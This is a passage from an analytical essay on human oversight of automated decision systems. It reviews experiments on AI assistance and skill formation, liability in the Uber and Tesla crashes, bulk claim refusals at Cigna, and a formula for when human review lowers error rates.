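Randomised experiments on learning give firmer evidence, though over much shorter periods. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All of them then immediately took a 27-point quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the other group.

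The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested participants on fractions, a skill that most adults once had. Some participants had an assistant that would give them each answer on request. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, participants who had been given the assistant solved 57 percent of these problems and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

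That comparison was biased against the assistant. The experimenters excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the assistant for answers. The final analysis kept 97 percent of the people with the assistant and 74 percent of those without it. A second experiment selected people by a test they took before the assistant was available, and the gap shrank to 71 percent against 77. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

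A third experiment, on reading comprehension, again found both effects. People who had lost an assistant solved 76 percent of the questions, against 89 percent in the comparison group, and skipped 8 percent, against 1 percent. Overall, the evidence that people do worse straight after losing an assistant is stronger than the evidence that they give up more. Participants also knew there was no penalty for a wrong or missing answer, whereas a benefits officer can't skip a claim so easily.

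In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people put six objects in order according to a set of rules. For 20 minutes, two of the three groups could give up a small part of their score to learn where one object belonged. Each request took 0.1 points from one group and 0.18 from the other. In a final round without help, all three groups were equally accurate, but the 0.1-point group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had help and 87 for the 0.18-point group. This is weak evidence that help harms skill, especially since 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

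Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that using AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken immediately afterwards without it. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided.

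The results probably differ because the assistants took over different parts of the work. In the fraction experiments, the assistant did exactly what the final problems tested. The undergraduates were tested on facts and concepts, but the assistant mostly relieved them of writing, which the test didn't measure, and they spent a larger share of their time reading and searching for information. If this explanation is right, an aid that fills in forms for a benefits officer should do little harm to the officer's knowledge of the rules, but one that works out entitlements may do more.

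Results also depend on the type of test. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults in Argentina solve a business problem with or without AI, and found no loss once the AI was removed. Less educated participants even kept a small part of their gain. But the follow-up asked participants to explain and recall the problem they had just worked on, so it measured their knowledge of that problem more than their skill at solving a new one.

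Most of these tests came within minutes, but in a 2025 trial by Barcaui, 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after their coursework. Those who had been allowed to use a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used observational data from a mathematics learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse in supervised tests on the kinds of problem that AI could easily solve, compared with other problems. In unsupervised tests, their odds of solving those same kinds of problem correctly rose by 85 percent relative to the others, presumably because they were using AI during the tests. An employer who lets staff take a skills test at their own desks could likewise record an improvement while skill was falling.

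### Answers and explanations

Many researchers think that asking an assistant for answers harms learning, while asking for explanations protects or improves it. This is plausible because someone who asks why an answer is right still has to think about the problem, and it matches a pattern in nearly all of these experiments.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people using the assistant and sorted them into six groups by how they used it. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent, and two who had it write code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86 percent. In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints or clarification.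 The undergraduates who had AI write for them handed in better essays at first, but this advantage was gone a week later.

But in all these cases people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who is curious about code will ask more questions about it and would probably have learned more anyway. The fraction experiment gives an idea of how large this effect could be. People who had the assistant but said they didn't use it solved 89 percent of the final problems, while the control group, who never had it, solved 77 percent. Almost nobody in either group had received help from AI, so most of that 12-point gap must come from the kind of person who declines help, or from chance. The gap is slightly larger than the one between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

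The groups are also very small. Contractor and Reyes classified only 9 percent of the students who used AI as having it do the work for them, which is probably fewer than ten people. People who asked for explanations mostly did only about as well as those who had no assistant. The 12 programmers in Shen and Tamkin's three better groups averaged about 69 percent on the quiz, much the same as the programmers without AI. In the fraction experiment, the people who asked for hints solved 76 percent of the problems, and the control group solved 77 percent.

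The logic-puzzle experiment suggests a slightly different explanation. The share of time participants spent working before they asked for help predicted how much they improved, though only barely, while the number of requests did not. How long to work before asking was, too, the participants' own choice.

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) sorts the learning trials by what the experimenters randomised and finds none that randomised how people actually used AI. The closest, a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey, randomised what the assistant would do. Compared with students who had no AI, those given an ordinary version of GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher on practice problems, but their later exam scores were 17 percent lower. Students given a version that offered hints instead of solutions scored 127 percent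 higher on practice problems, with no detectable loss in exam scores.

The trial is good evidence that giving answers freely can harm learning in mathematics, and that designers can avoid much of the harm. It doesn't show that hints teach more than ordinary practice, since the students with hints did no better in the exam. It also doesn't establish how actively students were thinking, because a student can use hints passively or check a ready-made answer carefully.

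### Judgment kept up by review alone

Final decision-makers judge an answer in every case, so advocates could argue that the role keeps their judgment in constant use. But researchers don't appear to have followed people for months or years while they only reviewed a machine's proposals, then tested whether they could still tell good ones from bad.

The programmers' quiz gives some reason to worry. If programmers learn to find errors in code by making and fixing their own, people who only review will gradually lose that skill or never gain it. A new officer who has never worked out an entitlement may not know where a calculation usually goes wrong.

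In a 1985 algebra experiment, however, Sweller and Cooper found that beginners who studied worked examples learned faster than those who solved the same problems themselves. Later research found that this advantage shrinks and can reverse as learners gain experience. An officer reviewing a machine's proposals also studies finished solutions, but unlike a textbook's, some of them are wrong. An officer who doesn't learn which ones may pick up the machine's mistakes along with its sound methods.

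Which effect is stronger may depend on experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work but not junior lawyers'. Perhaps senior lawyers can learn from a draft because they already know what a good patent application looks like, while beginners have little to compare it with. This suggests that an office that reserves reviewing for experienced officers, and automates the simple claims recruits used to learn from, will eventually run out of people who can review.

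### Remedies that researchers have tested

Bainbridge would have operators do the work by hand for a short period in each shift to preserve their skill. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people supervise an automated system in a simulated cockpit. Those who took over the automated task by hand for a short period in the middle were better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards. This result is encouraging for supervisors, but it concerns attention within an experiment and doesn't show that an hour of manual work each week preserves skill for ten years.

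Regular unaided practice may not be enough to preserve skill. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did 47 percent of their procedures without the software after it was introduced, and few employers would schedule that much unaided work. If the fall in detection was a loss of skill, this practice didn't prevent it. But the fall may have come from a change in patients or workload, in which case the study isn't evidence for or against unaided practice as a remedy.

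Where manual practice is impractical, people can train in simulators, but the design of the training matters. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies from their regular training, including a stall. When the emergencies came in the familiar way, the pilots responded well and similarly to one another. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots had practised responding to the emergencies but not recognising them, and the crew of Air France 447 had to recognise their stall before they could respond to it.

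Training can include surprise. Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, compared pilots who practised in a predictable sequence with pilots who practised varied problems in no predictable order. The second group did better in a surprise test. The experiment had only 20 pilots, and the test came soon after training, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts.

Refresher training also helps people keep their process control skills, at least over a few weeks. Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting skill decay*, taught people to start up a simulated plant and tested them again after a break. People who had a refresher during the break kept more of the skill than those who had none.

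For beginners, the most promising approach may be to reverse the usual arrangement, so that the person does the task and the machine comments. Fan reports that in a 2026 trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them, and improved by almost one standard deviation. The kind of comment also matters. In another trial, with 329 students, those who got only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than those who were told what to change.

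Later practice also affects how much people retain. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates attempt problems with an AI system before a lesson, then randomly assigned them to different kinds of practice. Some answered questions from memory at spaced intervals, on a fixed or adaptive schedule, while others studied with AI however they liked. Over seven weeks, retention depended on how this practice was structured, so a good first session wasn't enough.

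### A trial long enough to tell

None of these studies compares the three roles, and most last a few weeks or less. The trial of catch rates, which would randomly assign officers to one of the three designs or to no software, could also show how each role affects skill if it included new recruits and ran for at least two years. Half the officers in each design would also work unaided one day a week.

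Every six months, all officers would take a supervised test without software, using past claims with known answers. The test would measure the three abilities separately: assessing claims from scratch, finding mistakes in proposed decisions, and taking over a half-finished batch at short notice. At the end, the office would turn the software off for three months and test everyone again. If skills had recovered, the problem was mostly habit, and a short period of unaided work before any takeover might be enough. If they hadn't, the office would have to protect skill from the start.

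Fan proposes a similar programme for learners. It would record how consenting people use AI and link those records to tests of what they can do without it, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. This would test the claim about answers and explanations on people who hadn't all chosen their own method.

Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a fall in unaided detection from 28 to 23 percent would take about 1,190 unaided colonoscopies in each arm by the formula above, which treats every procedure as independent. The trial would need more than that because some doctors consistently find more than others. With 100 procedures per doctor and a correlation of only 0.02 between one doctor's results, the number roughly triples, to about 3,500 procedures by 35 doctors in each arm. Measuring every doctor's detection rate beforehand would reduce it somewhat.

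The software would also change during those two years, perhaps several times. If officers in the approval design grew worse at finding mistakes, critics could blame an older version. The office could partly answer that objection by using the same test claims and planted mistakes throughout and recording which version each officer had used.

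## Who answers when something goes wrong

An officer who can no longer spot a wrong refusal may still have to sign the letter that announces it. If the refusal leaves a family without money, they may want compensation, an explanation and somebody to blame, and a different person could be responsible for each.

Legal liability determines who must pay or face punishment. Employers are usually liable for mistakes their staff make at work, so the council may owe the family money even if its managers did nothing wrong. Moral blame belongs to whoever acted badly, which could be the officer or a manager who set a target that left no time to read the files. The duty to explain the decision belongs to whoever can give a true account of it, even when nobody was at fault.

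Advocates of all three roles can agree that moral responsibility should depend on a person's knowledge and real power to act. In the usual philosophical version of this condition, which Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) describe in *Don't blame me*, a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions contributed to it and they understood the situation well enough.

Backup supervisors are the least likely to have both the knowledge and the power to prevent a mistake, because they may learn of a problem only when there is no time left to act. Final decision-makers can always withhold approval, at least formally, but they know about a case only if they have time to read the file. People using an aid usually have both knowledge and power, though the tool can leave out information they need, such as a patient's chest pain in a visit note.

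### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, is the best-known account of how people get blamed for failures they had little control over. Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

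One of Elish's examples is the accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts still blame operator error. Elish argues that control is now spread among designers, managers and software, while people still look for somebody at the controls to hold responsible. Elish doesn't claim that operators in such cases are always blameless, or that companies always plan for them to take the blame.

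Awad, Levine and colleagues found some support for this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). They asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Real crashes often involve two mistakes, because the machine's error usually hurts someone only if the driver also supervises badly.

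### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo, at about 40 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car as its backup supervisor.

The NTSB reported in 2019 that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and never correctly predicted her path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

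Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations of the crash.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme. According to the NTSB, Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

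The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed, through inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and too little protection against complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

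Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. A year later, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

This outcome fits Elish's argument fairly well, even though Vasquez deserved some blame, since anyone in that seat could have looked at the road. But Uber had chosen the one-second delay, switched off a system that would probably have saved Herzberg's life and left one person to watch alone, and it had months to reconsider. Only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. This may be partly because prosecutors find it easier to prove one person's negligence over a few seconds than a company's over several months.

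### Key Largo, 2019

A year after the Tempe crash, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee had to watch the road throughout. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out the facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. About a minute before McGee crashed, the dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

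McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

McGee admitted that noticing a stop sign was his job, not the car's. He testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. If he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

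Tesla had much longer to act. In the three months he owned the car, McGee received 23 "strikeouts" after repeated warnings about inattention. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car in park and then back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on a two-lane county road.

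McGee settled with the victims separately. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to him and 33 percent to Tesla. Insurance Journal (2026) reports Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

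### The appeal and the settlements

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it. The plaintiffs had identified three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. Tesla replied that none of these was standard in the industry at the time, and that a company shouldn't have to pay because a reckless driver misused a safety feature.

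This argument is stronger for the braking than for the other two features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for things that aren't there and be hit from behind. Blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads carries less of that risk, and the NTSB had recommended such a block to Tesla and other carmakers after a fatal crash in 2016. But the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone while driving without Autopilot too, so it's uncertain whether a block would have saved Benavides.

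Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

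Tesla has since settled other cases before a jury could hear them. In 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving struck and killed Johna Story, a 71-year-old who had stepped out of her vehicle to help direct traffic on an Arizona highway. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the case ended in mid-2026 on undisclosed terms.

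In September 2026, Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, less than two months before trial. His Model S had driven into a fire truck that was blocking a California motorway with its lights flashing. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* reports that Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes, during which Mendoza generally kept hold of the wheel. The judge had let the family's misrepresentation claims go ahead and found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". The terms of this settlement are also secret. Such agreements may compensate a family well, but they leave the public without a finding on fault or a full explanation.

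### How far the verdict supports Elish

The jury assigned McGee, the driver, twice as much of the fault as Tesla, which had argued that he was entirely to blame. Elish would have expected both the verdict and the defence. A Tesla commercial had told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", which comes close to describing a moral crumple zone, though there is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial.

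The split would also have mattered much more if McGee had been the one who died. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes are the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver found 67 percent at fault would collect nothing, though California would only reduce the award. Two California juries cleared Tesla in other Autopilot cases in 2023.

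But the verdict also conflicts with an important part of Elish's argument, because blaming the driver did not protect the company. The jury saw how Tesla had marketed and monitored Autopilot, and punished the company severely. McGee also had more than a little control. He was pressing the accelerator, and both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

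Who appears responsible therefore depends largely on the period examined. In the last five seconds, the driver had nearly all the power to prevent the crash. In the three months before, Tesla had records of his inattention and could have restricted his use of Autopilot. An investigation that covers only the final seconds will nearly always find that the nearest person was to blame.

### Sixty thousand refusals in a month

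Final decision-makers can be in the same position without a crash. The clearest documented case is at the insurer Cigna, where medical directors, the doctors it employed to review claims, refused payment requests in about 1.2 seconds each. ProPublica reported that one of them rejected about 60,000 requests in a month, which is 20 hours of work at that speed. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off fifty refusals took about ten seconds.

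These doctors had the formal power to approve any request, but without opening the patients' files they knew almost nothing about what they were refusing. They couldn't have explained a refusal beyond repeating the mismatch the software had found. But they did know how little they were reading, and a doctor can decline to sign under such conditions. They therefore deserve some blame for taking part in the process, even if they couldn't have recognised any particular wrong refusal.

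The patients who sued in California in 2023 sued the company, not the doctors. Under their health plans, a medical director was supposed to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and the patients argued that signing off an algorithm's refusals in bulk didn't count as deciding. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead on that basis. A month earlier, a judge in Minnesota had allowed a similar contract claim against UnitedHealth, which had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff would make the decisions. Both rulings came at an early stage and determined only what the patients could try to prove.

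The doctors' signatures helped the insurer by making the software's refusals look like decisions by doctors. Unlike the people in Elish's pattern, however, the doctors didn't absorb the blame once the practice became public. The promise of a human decision became the basis of a claim against the insurer. An organisation that advertises human review may therefore face more legal risk than one that openly automates, at least where it promised the review in a contract.

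### Following or rejecting an aid's advice

A doctor who uses an aid has a more familiar legal position. In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and that this caused the injury. The tool's advice doesn't set that standard, so a doctor who gives an unusual dose can't defend it just by showing that the software recommended it.

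Price, Gerke and Cohen examined when doctors who use AI could be liable for harm in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A doctor who gives standard care is usually safe from liability, even if the tool correctly recommended something better. A doctor who follows the tool away from standard care risks liability if the patient is harmed. The law therefore encourages doctors to follow the tool only when it recommends what they would have done anyway, which loses much of the benefit of a tool that is better than current practice. This could change as such tools spread, because consulting them may become part of standard care.

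In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge, as jurors might, a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Doctors who followed the AI's advice to give standard care looked more reasonable than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended non-standard care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting its advice.

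Radiologists face a more specific problem, because the software may record what they dismissed. In a 2025 experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions of each case described the same mistake and differed only in the AI's role.

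| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist who overruled a correct AI did much worse than one who had no AI. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a radiologist whose software has marked a bleed has more reason to look again than one without software. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist gave little protection.

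But jurors see only the case that went wrong. A radiologist may have correctly dismissed hundreds of false alarms from the same software before dismissing a real warning. When Bernstein and colleagues told jurors how often the AI's warnings were false, fewer sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case, though the change was much smaller in the cancer case. A hospital's lawyers would therefore want to show jurors the software's error rates.

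These participants read short descriptions and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. But if radiologists expect real juries to react the same way, they have a reason to go along with the software even when they think it is wrong. More patients would then have unnecessary scans, and radiologists would be less useful as an independent check.

### When only one option is left

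Designers can also affect how responsible people feel. In the experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the drone handed over control and the screen showed six possible actions. An AI system could grey out actions as unsafe, so participants had six, four, two or one to choose from. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last situation the drone crashed whatever they did, and they then rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

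People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference to how responsible people felt.

Only the participants with one option made better decisions than the rest, because in the earlier situations the AI left them with the right answer. Reducing the choice from six options to two brought no measurable gain in accuracy. The restriction that improved safety therefore also weakened the participants' sense of responsibility. If the software can reduce the choice to one correct action, it's hard to see what the person contributes beyond being someone to hold responsible for an accident.

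Even these participants could have refused to act, though refusing wouldn't have saved the drone, and people in all the groups did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. An organisation could point to the option to refuse as proof that its overseer had a choice, and Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their results also suggest a subtler risk that if a designer offers one sensible option and one useless one, people might go on feeling responsible without having gained any real control.

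The experiment measured how responsible participants felt, not whom outsiders would blame. The abstract reports no change in how responsible participants thought the AI was, but the results section reports a significant difference between those with one option and those with six. The participants were beginners with nothing at stake. A professional who has signed a contract accepting responsibility for a drone might feel differently, and a court might hold them to the contract regardless of how they felt.

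### A named person or none

Many people who accept all this would still rather have a named person answer, even an imperfectly chosen one, than nobody. If nobody signs refusals, the benefits office and the software company may blame each other and send a claimant back and forth. An officer who has to sign them may also decline to take part in something plainly wrong, whereas software will follow its instructions.

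This is a good argument for naming somebody, but it doesn't show that the person named should be the one nearest the machine. Since 2016, British financial regulators have required banks to name a senior manager for each important area of the business. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, the regulator can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike a junior employee, such a manager can change staffing, targets and software. A benefits office could similarly name the manager who decides how many files each officer must review.

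Organisations can also be held directly responsible for what their software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316, bars companies that develop or use AI from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else was at fault, including their own operators.

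When a company pays compensation, somebody still has to find out what happened and explain it to the person affected. The officer who handled the claim may be the right person to name for this, even if the office pays and a manager takes the blame.

### Records that would make blame fairer

Accident investigators sometimes use what the psychologist James Reason called the substitution test. They ask whether someone with similar training and experience would probably have done the same in the operator's place. If so, blaming the operator is unfair and replacing them would achieve little.

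A benefits office could plant wrong refusals in test files to measure how many its officers catch. Suppose trained officers catch only 10 of 100 when they have two minutes for each file. An officer who misses one at that pace has done what nine in ten colleagues would do. If officers catch 90 of 100 when they have ten minutes for each file, there is much more reason to ask what went wrong when an officer with ten minutes misses one.

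The test needs more than a log of who clicked "approve".

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| What the screen showed, and when | Whether the person could have known of the problem |
| Time available for the case, and who set it | Whether they could have read the evidence |
| Options open to them, including stopping the system | Whether they had real power to change the result |
| What happened to colleagues who stopped or overrode it | Whether they could use that power without being penalised |
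| Earlier warnings, complaints and error rates | What managers and developers knew beforehand |

The last two matter most for Elish's concern, because they cover the months before the harm. In both crashes, the company had recordings of inattentive drivers that it could have acted on. An office can ease worries about workplace surveillance by recording managers' decisions as thoroughly as officers' and letting officers use the records in their own defence.

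It also matters who controls the records. In the Benavides case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, and an independent researcher later recovered it. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Tesla had argued two months earlier that the dispute over the data had nothing to do with the cause of the crash and had unfairly turned the jury against the company. Even if that is right, a driver shouldn't have to depend on the company that is blaming them to provide the evidence of what the car did.

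The EU's AI Act will help to some extent. Once its postponed rules apply, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified each match. But the Act doesn't generally require a record of how long a reviewer spent on a case, and an appeal over a refused benefit can easily take longer than the six months for which logs must be kept.

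A separate EU directive on product liability covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and, if the company fails to do so, can presume that the product was defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so it would help somebody injured by a car but not a family whose only loss was a benefit payment.

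## How to choose a role for a given task

A manager who may have to answer for a benefits office's mistakes should be able to explain why its officers were given their role. Part of the explanation is arithmetic, because the best role depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. But other considerations, such as a claimant's right to a hearing, can override the arithmetic.

### One formula for every role

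Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a claim. Let m be the machine's error rate. Let w be the chance that the final result is wrong when the machine is wrong, and u the chance that it is wrong when the machine is right. Then

total error = m × w + (1 − m) × u.

The term m × w is the machine error that remains, and (1 − m) × u is the error that people add. For a reviewer, w is one minus the catch rate. A machine working alone has w = 1 and u = 0, so its total error is m. The formula also covers people working without a machine, if w and u are their error rates on the claims that the machine would have got wrong and right, respectively.

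Review lowers the error rate only if m × w + (1 − m) × u is less than m. Rearranging gives a break-even rule:

(1 − w) / u > (1 − m) / m.

The left side is a reviewer's chance of overturning a wrong answer divided by their chance of overturning a right one. The right side is the number of right answers the machine gives for each wrong one. If the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If it is wrong 20 percent of the time, they must be more than 4 times as likely.

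This condition is hard for reviewers to meet when the machine is accurate. In the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists were right 46 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong and 82 percent when it was right. Their error rates were therefore 0.54 after a wrong suggestion (w) and 0.18 after a right one (u), which makes the ratio (1 − w)/u about 2.6. At those rates, radiologists would improve on the software only if it was wrong on more than about 28 percent of mammograms.

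### Ten thousand claims

Suppose the benefits office has 10,000 claims to decide. The values of w and u below are invented, and the last row assumes that people working alone make mistakes unrelated to the software's.

| Who decides | w | u | Wrong decisions if m = 5% | Wrong decisions if m = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1 | 0 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Machine with a backup supervisor | 0.9 | 0.001 | 460 | 1,808 |
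| Final decision-maker | 0.6 | 0.02 | 490 | 1,360 |
| Person with an aid | 0.5 | 0.03 | 535 | 1,240 |
| Person alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The three shared roles rank in the opposite order when the software's error rate is 20 percent instead of 5 percent, although the officers behave in the same way. At 5 percent, officers with an aid correct 250 of the software's 500 errors but spoil 285 of its 9,500 right answers. Backup supervisors correct only 50 errors but spoil only about 10 right answers. At 20 percent, the software makes far more errors and gives fewer right answers, so officers with an aid correct 1,000 errors and spoil 240 right answers.

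A poor aid can be worse than none. At 20 percent, people do best alone, because when the software is wrong, officers who see its advice are wrong half the time, compared with a tenth of the time for officers who never see it.

With these values, the machine alone is best while its error rate is below about 1 percent. A backup supervisor is best between about 1 and 6 percent, a final decision-maker between about 6 and 9 percent, and an aid between about 9 and 15 percent. Above about 15 percent, people should work alone. Another office would have different boundaries.

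The example also overstates how well reviewers of good software would perform, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If w for final decision-makers rose from 0.6 to 0.7 as the software improved, they would send out 540 wrong decisions at an error rate of 5 percent, more than the software would alone.

### Unequal harms and the cost of review

Counting errors gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong approval, and 5 percent of the software's proposed refusals and 5 percent of its proposed approvals are wrong. When an officer reviews a proposed refusal, overturning a wrong one prevents the more harmful error, while overturning a correct one causes the less harmful error, so the ratio the officer needs falls from 19 to 4.75. For a proposed approval, the harms are reversed and the ratio rises to 76.

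The final decision-makers in the example have a ratio of 20, so they should review refusals but not approvals. If 2,000 of the 10,000 proposals are refusals, and a wrong approval counts as one unit of harm, reviewing the refusals cuts the harm from 400 units to 278, while reviewing the approvals raises it to 848. These figures support letting software approve claims but not refuse them, though they depend on a judgement that one kind of error is four times as bad as the other.

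Review also takes time. If c is the cost of one review and h the harm of one error, in the same units, review is worth its cost when

h × [m × (1 − w) − (1 − m) × u] > c.

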